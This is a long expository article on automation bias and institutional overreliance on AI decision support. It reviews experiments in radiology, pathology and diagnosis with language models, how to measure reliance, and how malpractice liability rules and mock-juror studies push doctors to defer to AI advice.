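# Institutional overreliance on AI decision support: automation bias, liability and the evidence on outcomes

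## What overreliance on advisory AI means and how it is measured

A decision support system is software that gives a recommendation, a score or an alert to a person who keeps the formal power to decide. Radiologists use such systems to find suspicious areas on scans, health insurers use them to review treatment requests, and child-protection agencies use them to score incoming reports. Some judges see a computed risk score before they set bail. Overreliance means that the person deciding follows the software more than its quality warrants.

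Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than its accuracy warrants and to discount evidence against it. It can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on automated advice that is wrong. For example, a radiologist might read screening mammograms with a program that marks suspicious regions before she opens the scan. If the program marks a harmless fold of tissue, she might call the patient back for a biopsy that she would not have ordered from her own reading. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. If the program marks nothing on another scan, the radiologist might miss a small tumour that she would have found by searching the image herself.

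Her colleague has the opposite problem. The program once embarrassed him with a false alarm, and he now dismisses marks that he would take seriously from another radiologist. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, which means rejecting automated advice that one would accept from a person, or that is better than one's own judgment. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that people use advice from humans more than advice from AI in some settings and less in others. A radiologist can also show selective adherence, following the program when it fits what she already believes and ignoring it when it does not. This is most worrying when the prior belief is a prejudice, which is why *Michael is better than Mehmet* examines it in hiring.

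An override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation, and deference is a decision that follows it, for whatever reason. Both terms are neutral. A radiologist who does her job by studying the scan, finding the tumour and agreeing with the system's flag has still deferred.

### History of the concept

Research on automation bias began in aviation. By the 1990s cockpit computers were planning fuel-efficient routes, navigating and diagnosing faults, and psychologists working with NASA wanted to know how this affected pilots' own checking. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights that contained opportunities for errors of omission and commission. They defined automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Skitka later tested whether omission errors were just ordinary inattention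 by comparing students who had an automated aid with students who had none. Her results, published in *Automation*, her final report to NASA, and given below, showed that they were not.

A separate line of research dealt with complacency, the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to stop watching it closely. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on complacency and automation bias and proposed a single model of both based on attention. In their account, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, as can happen to a radiologist with a long worklist. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed the research with a focus on healthcare. They reported that most studies found better overall performance with clinical decision support, but that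 people often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce. A system can therefore be worth having even if it causes some mistakes that nobody would have made without it.

### Overreliance by a person and by an institution

So far, this section has considered only the individual reader's thinking. The same radiologist might work in a hospital that requires her to open the program's result before she signs. She must justify any disagreement with it in writing, but not agreement, and she knows that a lawyer may later read the record. When she judges that a flag is probably wrong, she calls the patient back anyway.

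Institutional overreliance occurs when an organisation's rules, incentives or routines lead people to defer to AI advice more than its quality justifies. A patient can get a needless biopsy this way even if the doctor weighed the advice correctly and so has no automation bias.

Overreliance is usually defined as a behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), a paper on large language models, follows this definition and distinguishes overreliance from trust, which is a state of mind. People may rely on a system they do not much trust, to save time or avoid risk. The paper also describes both individual and institutional effects. For example, a doctor may follow an incorrect AI diagnosis, while a hospital may introduce AI diagnostics without adequate ways to verify them. In the longer run, the hospital's departments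 may reorganise their work around the system and reduce human oversight. Individual and institutional overreliance reinforce each other. Ibrahim and colleagues write that when organisations treat AI as authoritative, individual staff come to over-rely on it because they infer that checking is unnecessary.

The remedies differ, however, because teaching people about automation bias will do little for someone who already suspects that the flag is wrong and follows it to protect herself. There is also much less experimental evidence on the institutional side. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers. These experiments can show how people weigh advice, but because such participants have no licence to lose and no supervisor counting their overrides,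 they can show little about how a hospital's paperwork affects a doctor's decisions.

### The arithmetic of taking advice

Whether advice helps depends on three quantities. Let *a* be the share of advice that is right. Let *s* be the share of final decisions that are right when the advice is right, and *r* the share that are right when the advice is wrong. Then

team accuracy = *a*·*s* + (1 − *a*)·*r*

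The first term counts the good advice the person accepts, and the second counts the bad advice she catches. Automation bias lowers *r*, while algorithm aversion lowers *s*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the radiologist is right on 80% of scans when she works alone. When she uses the program, she accepts nearly all of its good advice (*s* = 0.97) and catches one in five of its mistakes (*r* = 0.20). If the program is right 90% of the time, then out of 1,000 scans it is right on 900 and wrong on 100. She gets 873 of the 900 right and corrects 20 of the 100 mistakes, so the team is right on 893 scans, or 89.3%, well above the 80% she achieves alone. If the program is right only 75% of the time, the same behaviour gives 0.75 × 0.97 + 0.25 × 0.20, or 77.8%, which is worse than she does alone.

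To find the break-even point, we set the team's accuracy equal to her accuracy alone and solve for *a*, which gives (0.80 − 0.20) / (0.97 − 0.20), or about 78%. The break-even point falls as *r* rises. If she caught half of the program's mistakes, it would be about 64%, and the 75% program would help her. Real readers vary widely in how often they catch mistakes. In a mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of scans correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced ones.

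Skitka's experiment measured the same trade-off. Eighty students ran a simplified flight simulation in which they tracked a target with a joystick while responding to gauges and map markers. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Over 100 events, the aid was right 88 times, failed to announce 6 events, and gave a wrong instruction 6 times. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

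Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 events on average, and those without it to 83.68. The aided students missed 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for the unaided students, and followed 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions. In the formula, *a* is 0.88, *s* is about 0.94 and *r* is about 0.47, which gives the observed 88.7%. Aided students made about 11 more correct responses than unaided students on the events where the aid was right, and about 6 fewer on the events where it was wrong.

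Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what the twelve events were. The formula counts every error equally, but a missed tumour is much worse than an unnecessary second look. A hospital would need to run the calculation separately for scans with and without cancer, or weight each kind of mistake by the harm it causes.

### Why agreement and override rates mislead

Hospitals and agencies can easily count how often staff agree with a system. For yes-or-no decisions, the formula also gives this number, because staff agree with the system whenever they accept good advice or fail to catch bad advice.

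| Program is right | Team is right | Radiologist agrees with program | Compared with 80% alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.3% | 95.3% | better |
| 75% | 77.8% | 92.8% | worse |

An auditor who saw only the agreement column would worry more about the first row, where the program works well. Good advice should produce high agreement, since a perfect reader would agree with the 90% program 90% of the time. A low override rate doesn't show that the advice is good, either. In the second row, the radiologist overrides about 73 recommendations in 1,000, although 250 are wrong.

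*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example of how people who follow an AI equally often can differ in accuracy. In the example, the AI is right in two cases out of three, and a person follows it in two cases out of three. With twelve loan applications, as in the paper's pilot study, the AI makes eight good recommendations and four bad ones, and the person follows eight. If the person follows exactly the eight good ones, all twelve decisions are right. If the person overrides four good ones instead, only four decisions are right. Accuracy can therefore range from 33.3% to 100% at the same follow rate.

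Even when we know who was right in every case, we can disagree about whether someone relies on a program too much or too little. In the first row, the team scores 89.3% and the program alone would score 90%. The radiologist would have done slightly better by copying the program every time, which suggests that she relies on it too little. Yet 80 of her 107 errors come from accepting wrong advice and 27 from rejecting right advice, which suggests that she relies on it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, identified this contradiction in the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which expects people to accept right advice and reject wrong advice even though they can't do that without already knowing the answer.

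Guo and colleagues propose a fairer comparison. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she adopts the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own first answer. The benchmark is an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two answers and picks the one with the better expected result. A person over-relies if her reliance level is higher than the benchmark's and under-relies if it is lower. They then split the shortfall in results into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases, even if the overall rate is right. The radiologist in the first row may well have more discrimination loss than reliance loss, and if so, telling her to trust the program less would make her results worse.

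### What a useful measurement records

Measuring overreliance requires at least four facts about each case: the person's own answer before the advice, the advice, the final decision, and the correct answer, as later established. When the person's first answer and the advice agree, nobody can infer reliance from the result. When they differ and one of them is right, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes.

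| First answer | Advice | What the person does | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | keeps her answer | correct self-reliance |
| right | wrong | switches | over-reliance |
| wrong | right | switches | correct AI reliance |
| wrong | right | keeps her answer | incorrect self-reliance |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out two ratios based on the table. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the lower half in which the person switched, and relative self-reliance is the share in the upper half in which the person kept their original answer. Someone who does well on both can tell good advice from bad. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) instead reports how often people switched to wrong recommendations and how often they rejected right ones.

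Asking people how much they trust a system is a poor way to measure overreliance. The students in Skitka's study underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends that evaluators measure objective performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust.

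Overreliance is harder to measure for the radiologist at the start of this section, because she sees the flag before she reads the scan and so gives no first answer to compare with her final one. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people committed to an answer before seeing the advice. This produces clean data, but it also forces people to think first, so these experiments may understate how much people rely on advice they see from the start. When the flag comes first, researchers can use a comparison group that reads the same scans without the program.

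The comparison group is also needed to interpret *r*. A low value can indicate overreliance, but it may also occur because the scans that fool the program are hard for people too. If *r* is 0.20, the bad advice did a great deal of damage if unaided radiologists would get 80% of those scans right, but none if they would get only 20% right. Skitka could attribute the missed events to the aid only because unaided students caught 97% of the same events.

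A hospital could collect most of this data by having second readers review a random sample of scans without the flags and then following up with the patients. Requiring a human to make the final decision doesn't provide any of it. To distinguish automation bias from institutional overreliance, the hospital would also need to make it easier or harder to disagree with the program. For example, it could stop requiring written justification for overrides while keeping the same program and radiologists. If the radiologists then overrode wrong flags more often, the paperwork had been causing some of the deference.

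## How professionals respond when the advice is wrong

Most experiments on automation bias try to estimate *r*, the share of decisions that people get right when the advice is wrong. Researchers attach advice to a set of cases, make some of it wrong, and count how often people follow the wrong advice. Finding out what the same people would have decided without advice is harder, and several of the main experiments do not measure this.

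### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

The 45.5% and 19.8% figures above come from an early benchmark, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, they asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system that the radiologists believed was real. For each mammogram, the radiologist chose a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious it looks. The suggested category was right for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

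| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better when the suggestions were wrong, though even the most experienced got over half of those scans wrong. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, the kind of mistake that leads to needless follow-up.

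The 60-point fall in the first row is the difference between accuracy with good advice and accuracy with bad advice. Good advice presumably helped, so bad advice would account for only part of the fall. If an inexperienced reader working alone would get 60% of these scans right (an invented figure), good suggestions added about 20 points and bad ones took away about 40. The researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with reading without AI, Diagnostic Imaging reported.

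*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the mark. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With so few readers, the result for the very experienced group might not hold elsewhere, but the drop among inexperienced readers is large.

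Those were errors of commission, but researchers who look for errors of omission find them too. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. With the AI, they also fixated on those cancers less often and for less time. The lack of a mark seems to have changed where they looked as well as what they concluded. The researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, a practice whose effects are discussed below.

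### Physicians using a language model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, gives advice in prose, and its errors can be harder to spot than a misplaced mark. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using such models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered, and for the other half the researchers inserted errors into three of the six.

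Physicians who did not know which group each participant was in then scored the answers for diagnosis, use of evidence and proposed next steps. The group with clean recommendations averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This gap is an average over all six cases, so it understates the loss on the three with flawed recommendations. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the loss on the other three was about 28 points.

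Like the mammography experiment, the trial didn't test anyone working without recommendations. It also can't show whether the course helped because, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, every participant had taken it.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 real patient cases, each with a scan and a short description, and asked for a diagnosis in free text. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4, and the researchers left its mistakes in. One of these groups saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, which was wrong in a quarter of the cases. When the advice was wrong, the radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis about 25% to 31% of the time, though some of them would surely have made the same mistake alone. Overall, this group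 did about as well as the group without AI. Two other groups saw longer explanations, and their results were very different.

### Errors from a working system

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used the errors that a working AI system made on its own, so the researchers did not have to choose which errors to plant. The 28 participants, pathology experts who mostly had over 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. This estimate matters because genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to give a reliable result. Each expert judged 20 images alone and then, two weeks later, judged the same images with the AI's estimate on screen. About half of the AI's cell detections were highly accurate and the rest had substantial errors.

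To count automation bias, the researchers treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one common kind of DNA test. Experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold in only 67 of 560 aided estimates. The switch corrected a wrong estimate in 29 cases and replaced a correct one with a wrong one in the other 38. Those 38 cases are the reported automation bias rate of 7%, which fits the range of 6% to 11% that Goddard and colleagues had found in earlier medical studies.

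This 7% is lower than the mammography figure but not directly comparable with it, because the denominator is every aided estimate, including those where the AI was right. The share that went wrong must be higher among cases where the AI could have misled someone. However, an expert who puts an image at 27% one day might well put it at 23% two weeks later without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, which a second unaided round would have measured.

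By this yes-or-no count, the AI did slightly more harm than good, with 38 correct answers becoming wrong and 29 wrong answers becoming correct. Yet the experts' estimates were, on average, closer to the true percentage when they had the AI. Both can be true because an estimate can move closer to the truth on most images and still fall on the wrong side of a threshold on a few.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far each expert moved towards the AI. The standard measure is the weight of advice:

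weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first says 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% gives the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. The experts averaged 0.51 on a version of this measure that always stays between 0 and 1. The researchers call this moderate anchoring, meaning that the experts' final estimates moved towards the AI's. Taking the midpoint is sensible when an adviser is about as good as you are and has judged the case independently, so this isn't clearly a mistake. More troublingly, the experts also moved towards the AI's poor estimates, although by less.

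### Outcomes that contradict the system

In all these experiments, people judged cases without learning the outcomes. In practice, doctors see whether their patients recover and might notice a bad system that way. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this on 223 physicians in two experiments. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with a rare, invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half not very sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

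In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of how the AI had labelled them. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" but to only 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. Their average rating was 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. So on average they overrated the drug for the first group and judged it almost perfectly for the second, but they still withheld it from many patients it would have helped.

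In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so the drug had no effect and the correct rating was zero. The average ratings were 67.6 and 47.2.

People watched 60 outcomes and missed this partly because following the label affects what a physician gets to see. In the first experiment, a typical physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, far too few to learn how such patients do without the drug. Someone who trusts the label therefore collects little evidence against it. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study of lay people.

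The researchers also offer a more charitable reading, that physicians learn to work within tested classifications and to set them aside only for strong reasons. Here they faced an unknown disease with no other guidance, and nobody had told them whether the AI had been validated. Deferring to it at the start was reasonable, but their final ratings are harder to defend because they had seen the outcomes by then. However, the experiment had no group that saw unlabelled patients, so it can't separate the effect of the AI's labels from people's general tendency to credit a treatment when most patients get better.

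### Giving an answer instead of "I don't know"

A doctor who is unsure can order another test or ask a colleague, but experiments that force everyone to pick an answer leave out this option. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which participants could always decline to answer. The researchers asked 3,132 people from the general public six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Some participants could consult an AI, and the researchers chose the questions and the model so that its advice was almost always wrong.

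People declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions without AI, depending on the experiment, and between 1% and 8% when AI was available. They also did worse with AI available. In the second experiment, with no money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 28% without AI to 10% with it, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9.

Financial incentives helped a little. When participants earned ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, those with access to the AI consulted it on an average of 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. In the third experiment, the researchers repeated the reminder about money before every question. People with AI then declined to answer 8% of questions instead of 2%, while people who faced the same stakes without AI declined 41%.

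Participants in the study by Marcoccia and colleagues may have had no reason to expect wrong answers. When the researchers tried the questions on leading models, the models were frequently right on all but the hardest one, so a person used to such assistants had decent grounds for trusting this one. The researchers therefore go too far in arguing that, because the advice was usually wrong, the result cannot be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The study does still show that once participants were offered an answer, almost none of them treated their own ignorance as a reason to hold back. The study did not test whether doctors would do the same with patients.

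### Is the effect specific to machines?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. A physician who hears a wrong diagnosis from a senior colleague may also stop looking for the right one. If so, a trial that plants errors in a chatbot's output measures the effect of misinformation, and calling that effect "automation bias" implies that it depends on the advice coming from a machine, which the trial didn't test.

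To separate the two accounts, researchers need a group that receives the same wrong advice on the same cases but believes it comes from a person. If people defer to machines in particular, the wrong advice should worsen their decisions more when it is labelled as AI. A further group with no advice would show how much the wrong advice worsens decisions under either label.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) made the first of these comparisons. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who also read chest X-rays but have less training in it. Each participant diagnosed eight X-rays with the help of written advice, which was wrong for two of them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the participants were told that it came from an AI system and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

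Wrong advice made diagnoses much less accurate, whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI, and the label made no significant difference. Among the radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice and another 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% misdiagnosed both and 17% got both right. The radiologists rated the same advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but relied on it just as much.

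This is good evidence for the objection, and no other experiment in this section tests it directly.

| Experiment | How much of the advice was wrong | Compared with no advice? | Compared with a person's advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 suggestions | no | no |
| Gaube and colleagues | 2 of 8 cases | no | yes |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases in one group | no | no |
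| Spitzer and colleagues | 20% to 35%, depending on format | yes | no |
| Rosbach and colleagues | substantial errors in about half | yes | no |
| Vinas and colleagues | labels carried no information | no | no |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | nearly all | yes | no |

However, two wrong cases per physician are too few to rule out a modest difference between the labels. Changing the label also tests only the effect of what people believe about the source, and real software differs from a colleague in other ways. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague, and can then discuss it with them, whereas software may present its conclusion at the outset and usually can't be questioned.

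Even if the objection is entirely right, much of the practical worry remains, because people can rely too much on a program even if they are just as gullible about advice from humans. A radiologist asks a colleague about the occasional scan, but a program gives advice on every one, and if it consistently misreads some kind of scan, all the radiologists who use it receive the same wrong advice. The objection does undermine the idea that people would be safe if they stopped thinking of computers as infallible, since the radiologists who were told the advice came from an AI already thought less of it.

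### Why people follow wrong advice

One proposed cause is the effort of checking. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the marked spot, but to check a written diagnosis she has to redo much of the reasoning. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that this is why AI has helped more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, but labels the idea an untested hypothesis. The X-ray experiment offers some indirect support. Gaube and colleagues found that wrong advice was more convincing on cases where seeing the error took extra steps or analysis. Two cases with a large gap between good and bad advice involved areas behind the heart and at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss disease. With only eight cases, though, it is hard to separate the effort of checking from the difficulty of the case. Effort also can't be the only cause, because the people in the film quiz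 could have declined to answer without any effort.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. The pathologists made half of their estimates against a ten-second countdown. They abandoned right answers equally often with and without it, 19 times in 280 estimates in each case. But the countdown made them rely more on the AI, raising the average weight they gave its advice from 0.48 to 0.54. When they were misled, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues caution that pressure in a real laboratory comes from a backlog of cases rather than a clock, and that earlier studies disagree about whether hurried people rely on automation more or less.

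Inexperience is the most consistently supported predictor of following wrong advice. Novices followed wrong suggestions more than experts did in both the mammography and the aneurysm experiments. Among the pathologists, each step up in experience (from under 5 years to 5–10, 10–15 and over 15) was associated with a weight of advice about 0.06 lower. The protection seems to come from skill at the particular task, since doctors in the invented-disease experiments, who averaged about 12 years of practice, were misled by the labels much as lay people had been. Experience also doesn't explain all the differences among specialists. Gaube and colleagues found that none of the personal traits they had recorded, including years of experience, predicted which physicians would follow wrong advice.

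Pathologists who felt surer of their unaided estimates gave the AI slightly less weight, but those who felt surer while using it gave it more. Agreement with the AI may have made them confident, rather than the reverse. Radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reported something similar. When they changed their confidence but not their reading after seeing the AI's output, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI over their own first judgment. When they changed the reading, they cited an overlooked finding about as often as trust in the AI.

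An experiment by Spitzer and colleagues suggests that the form of an explanation matters more than its fluency in making wrong advice persuasive. One group of radiologists saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, and another saw GPT-4's reasoning step by step. Both formats ran to about 200 words. When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists still gave it in 63% of cases if its justification was correct and in 80% if the justification was also wrong. When the step-by-step reasoning reached a wrong diagnosis, they followed it in only 30% of cases, about as often as they followed a wrong diagnosis that came with little or no explanation.

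The result is surprising because doctors use lists of alternatives to avoid settling on one answer too early. A chain of reasoning may give an expert something to disagree with, whereas a list of five plausible answers may look as if someone has already weighed the alternatives. The result should be treated with caution, because the model was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and not always on the same ones, so one or two deceptive scans may account for part of the 80%.

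Advice that arrives before doctors have formed their own view may set an anchor and send them looking for signs that confirm it. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. None of the experiments above randomly assigned professionals to see the advice before or after they committed to an answer. The closest was the last film quiz experiment, which tested a related question by showing the AI's answer automatically instead of on request. People declined to answer about as rarely as before. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* summarises research in which it made no difference whether doctors saw the good suggestions or the bad ones first. That is mildly reassuring about the mammography experiment, where ten correct suggestions came before any wrong ones.

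### What planted errors do to the estimates

Experimenters raise the error rate of the advice because a good system might not make enough mistakes to study in a short session. In the mammography experiment, the error rate was 30% on the test scans, far above that of systems in clinical use, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. This exaggerates the total harm. Inexperienced readers were right about 62% of the time across the 40 test scans. If they had behaved the same way with a program that was wrong on 5% of scans, they would have been right about 77% of the time.

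Readers in the laboratory would probably have behaved differently if the wrong suggestions had been rarer. Research on complacency found that people watch a reliable machine less closely, and a reader who sees a wrong suggestion every third or fourth scan has plenty of chances to grow suspicious. With rarer errors, she might catch a smaller share of them. A high error rate in a study can therefore overstate the damage done over a day's work and understate how likely any single error is to go unnoticed. Multiplying the laboratory figure by a real system's error rate corrects only the overstatement.

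Another problem with simulated advice is that the experimenter chooses which cases get wrong advice. A real system sometimes errs on an ambiguous scan that people would also struggle with, so its advice does little extra harm, and sometimes makes a mistake that no person would make, which an expert spots at once. An experimenter who plants believable errors on cases that people would otherwise get right will find more harm than either kind of real error would cause. The pathology and GPT-4 experiments are therefore a better guide to practice than the mammography one, even though their main figures are less striking. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis, covering tasks such as reading electrocardiograms and prescribing drugs, in which wrong advice from decision support raised the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgment by 26%.

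These experiments involved no real patients, so participants may have been more careless than they would be at work. The film quiz suggests that even ten cents can make people somewhat more careful. But the professionals also worked without the paperwork and legal worries of a real hospital.

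## How liability rules can make following the AI the safer choice

A patient can sue a radiologist over a missed tumour, and *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which over 52% reported fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. If a radiologist expects a court to treat a mistake more harshly when she overrode the AI than when she followed it, she has a reason to follow its advice even when she thinks the advice is probably wrong.

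### How courts judge negligence

A patient who sues for negligence must usually prove that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. To decide whether there was a breach, a court compares what the doctor did with the standard of care, the conduct it expects of a reasonably competent professional. A radiologist can therefore make a mistake without being negligent, for example by missing a tumour that most competent radiologists would also have missed.

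Judges and jurors rarely know what a competent radiologist would have seen, so they depend on experts. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compares how courts in the United States and Germany use them. In the United States, each side hires its own experts and a lay jury commonly decides whom to believe. In Germany, the court appoints an independent expert, whose opinion often settles the matter.

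In English law, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice and the practice has a logical basis. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) traces this test to two cases. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy because the staff gave him no relaxant drugs and did not restrain him. He lost because doctors at the time disagreed about these precautions. *Bolitho* (1997) made the second condition clear, so a court can reject a common practice that new research or technology has made indefensible. Many American courts similarly protect a doctor who follows a respectable minority of the profession.

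Under these tests, a doctor who does what her colleagues do usually has a defence even if the patient is harmed, but she has to explain any departure from a clinical guideline.

### Eight combinations of advice and response

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) examines what existing American liability rules imply for a doctor who gets advice from an AI. Its example is an ovarian cancer drug that doctors usually give at a standard dose, although a few patients might do better on a much higher one. The paper considers eight cases, which differ in whether the AI recommends the standard or the higher dose, whether that advice is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it.

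| AI recommends | Advice is | Doctor | Dose given | Patient | Doctor's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | right | follows | standard | does well | no claim |
| standard | right | rejects | higher | harmed | probably liable |
| standard | wrong | follows | standard | harmed | protected |
| standard | wrong | rejects | higher | does well | no claim |
| higher | right | follows | higher | does well | no claim |
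| higher | right | rejects | standard | harmed | protected |
| higher | wrong | follows | higher | harmed | probably liable |
| higher | wrong | rejects | standard | does well | no claim |

In the four of eight rows where the patient is harmed, the doctor's liability depends only on the dose she gave. She is protected if she gave the standard dose, even if the AI correctly recommended more, and exposed if she gave the higher dose, even if the AI recommended it. On this analysis, the law rewards doctors for following custom, whatever the AI recommends.

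Price and colleagues concluded that the safest way to use medical AI is as "a confirmatory tool", according to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. A doctor who used it that way would follow the AI only when it recommended the usual treatment, and so would lose whatever the AI could add to usual practice.

Two rows of the table could change if following AI became customary. A doctor who gave a harmful higher dose on the AI's advice would gain a defence, and a doctor who rejected correct advice to give a higher dose would lose her defence. HealthExec reported that Price and colleagues expected doctors to gain the new defence well before they faced the new liability. In the meantime, a doctor would be protected whether she followed the AI or rejected its advice, so she would have more freedom than she has now. The law creates pressure to defer to the AI only if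 doctors can be penalised for overriding it.

The scheme also suits treatment better than diagnosis. A doctor choosing a dose can fall back on the standard one, but a radiologist deciding whether a scan shows bleeding has no standard answer to use. If the program marked a bleed and she didn't report it, the mark is evidence that the bleed was visible.

### What mock jurors think about the dose

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment on how potential jurors judge the four harmful combinations. In March 2020, the researchers recruited a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults, each of whom read one version of the cancer case. The standard dose was 900 mg and the higher one 4,500 mg. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with a higher rating meaning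 less liability. The researchers excluded about a third of participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks, which left 1,356. The results were similar when everyone was included.

In 2023 Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults. The table shows both sets of average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Dose given | 2020, AI followed | 2020, AI rejected | 2023, AI followed | 2023, AI rejected |
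|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| higher | 5.09 | 3.87 | 5.16 | 4.74 |

In 2020, following the AI raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points at either dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68, so potential jurors cared about both but more about whether the doctor followed the AI. They rated the doctor who gave five times the standard dose on the AI's advice (5.09) slightly above the doctor who rejected that advice and gave the standard dose (4.55). By contrast, Price and colleagues' analysis implies that the first doctor is probably liable and the second is protected. Tobia and colleagues regard the difference between these two ratings as small, and in 2023 it was no longer statistically significant.

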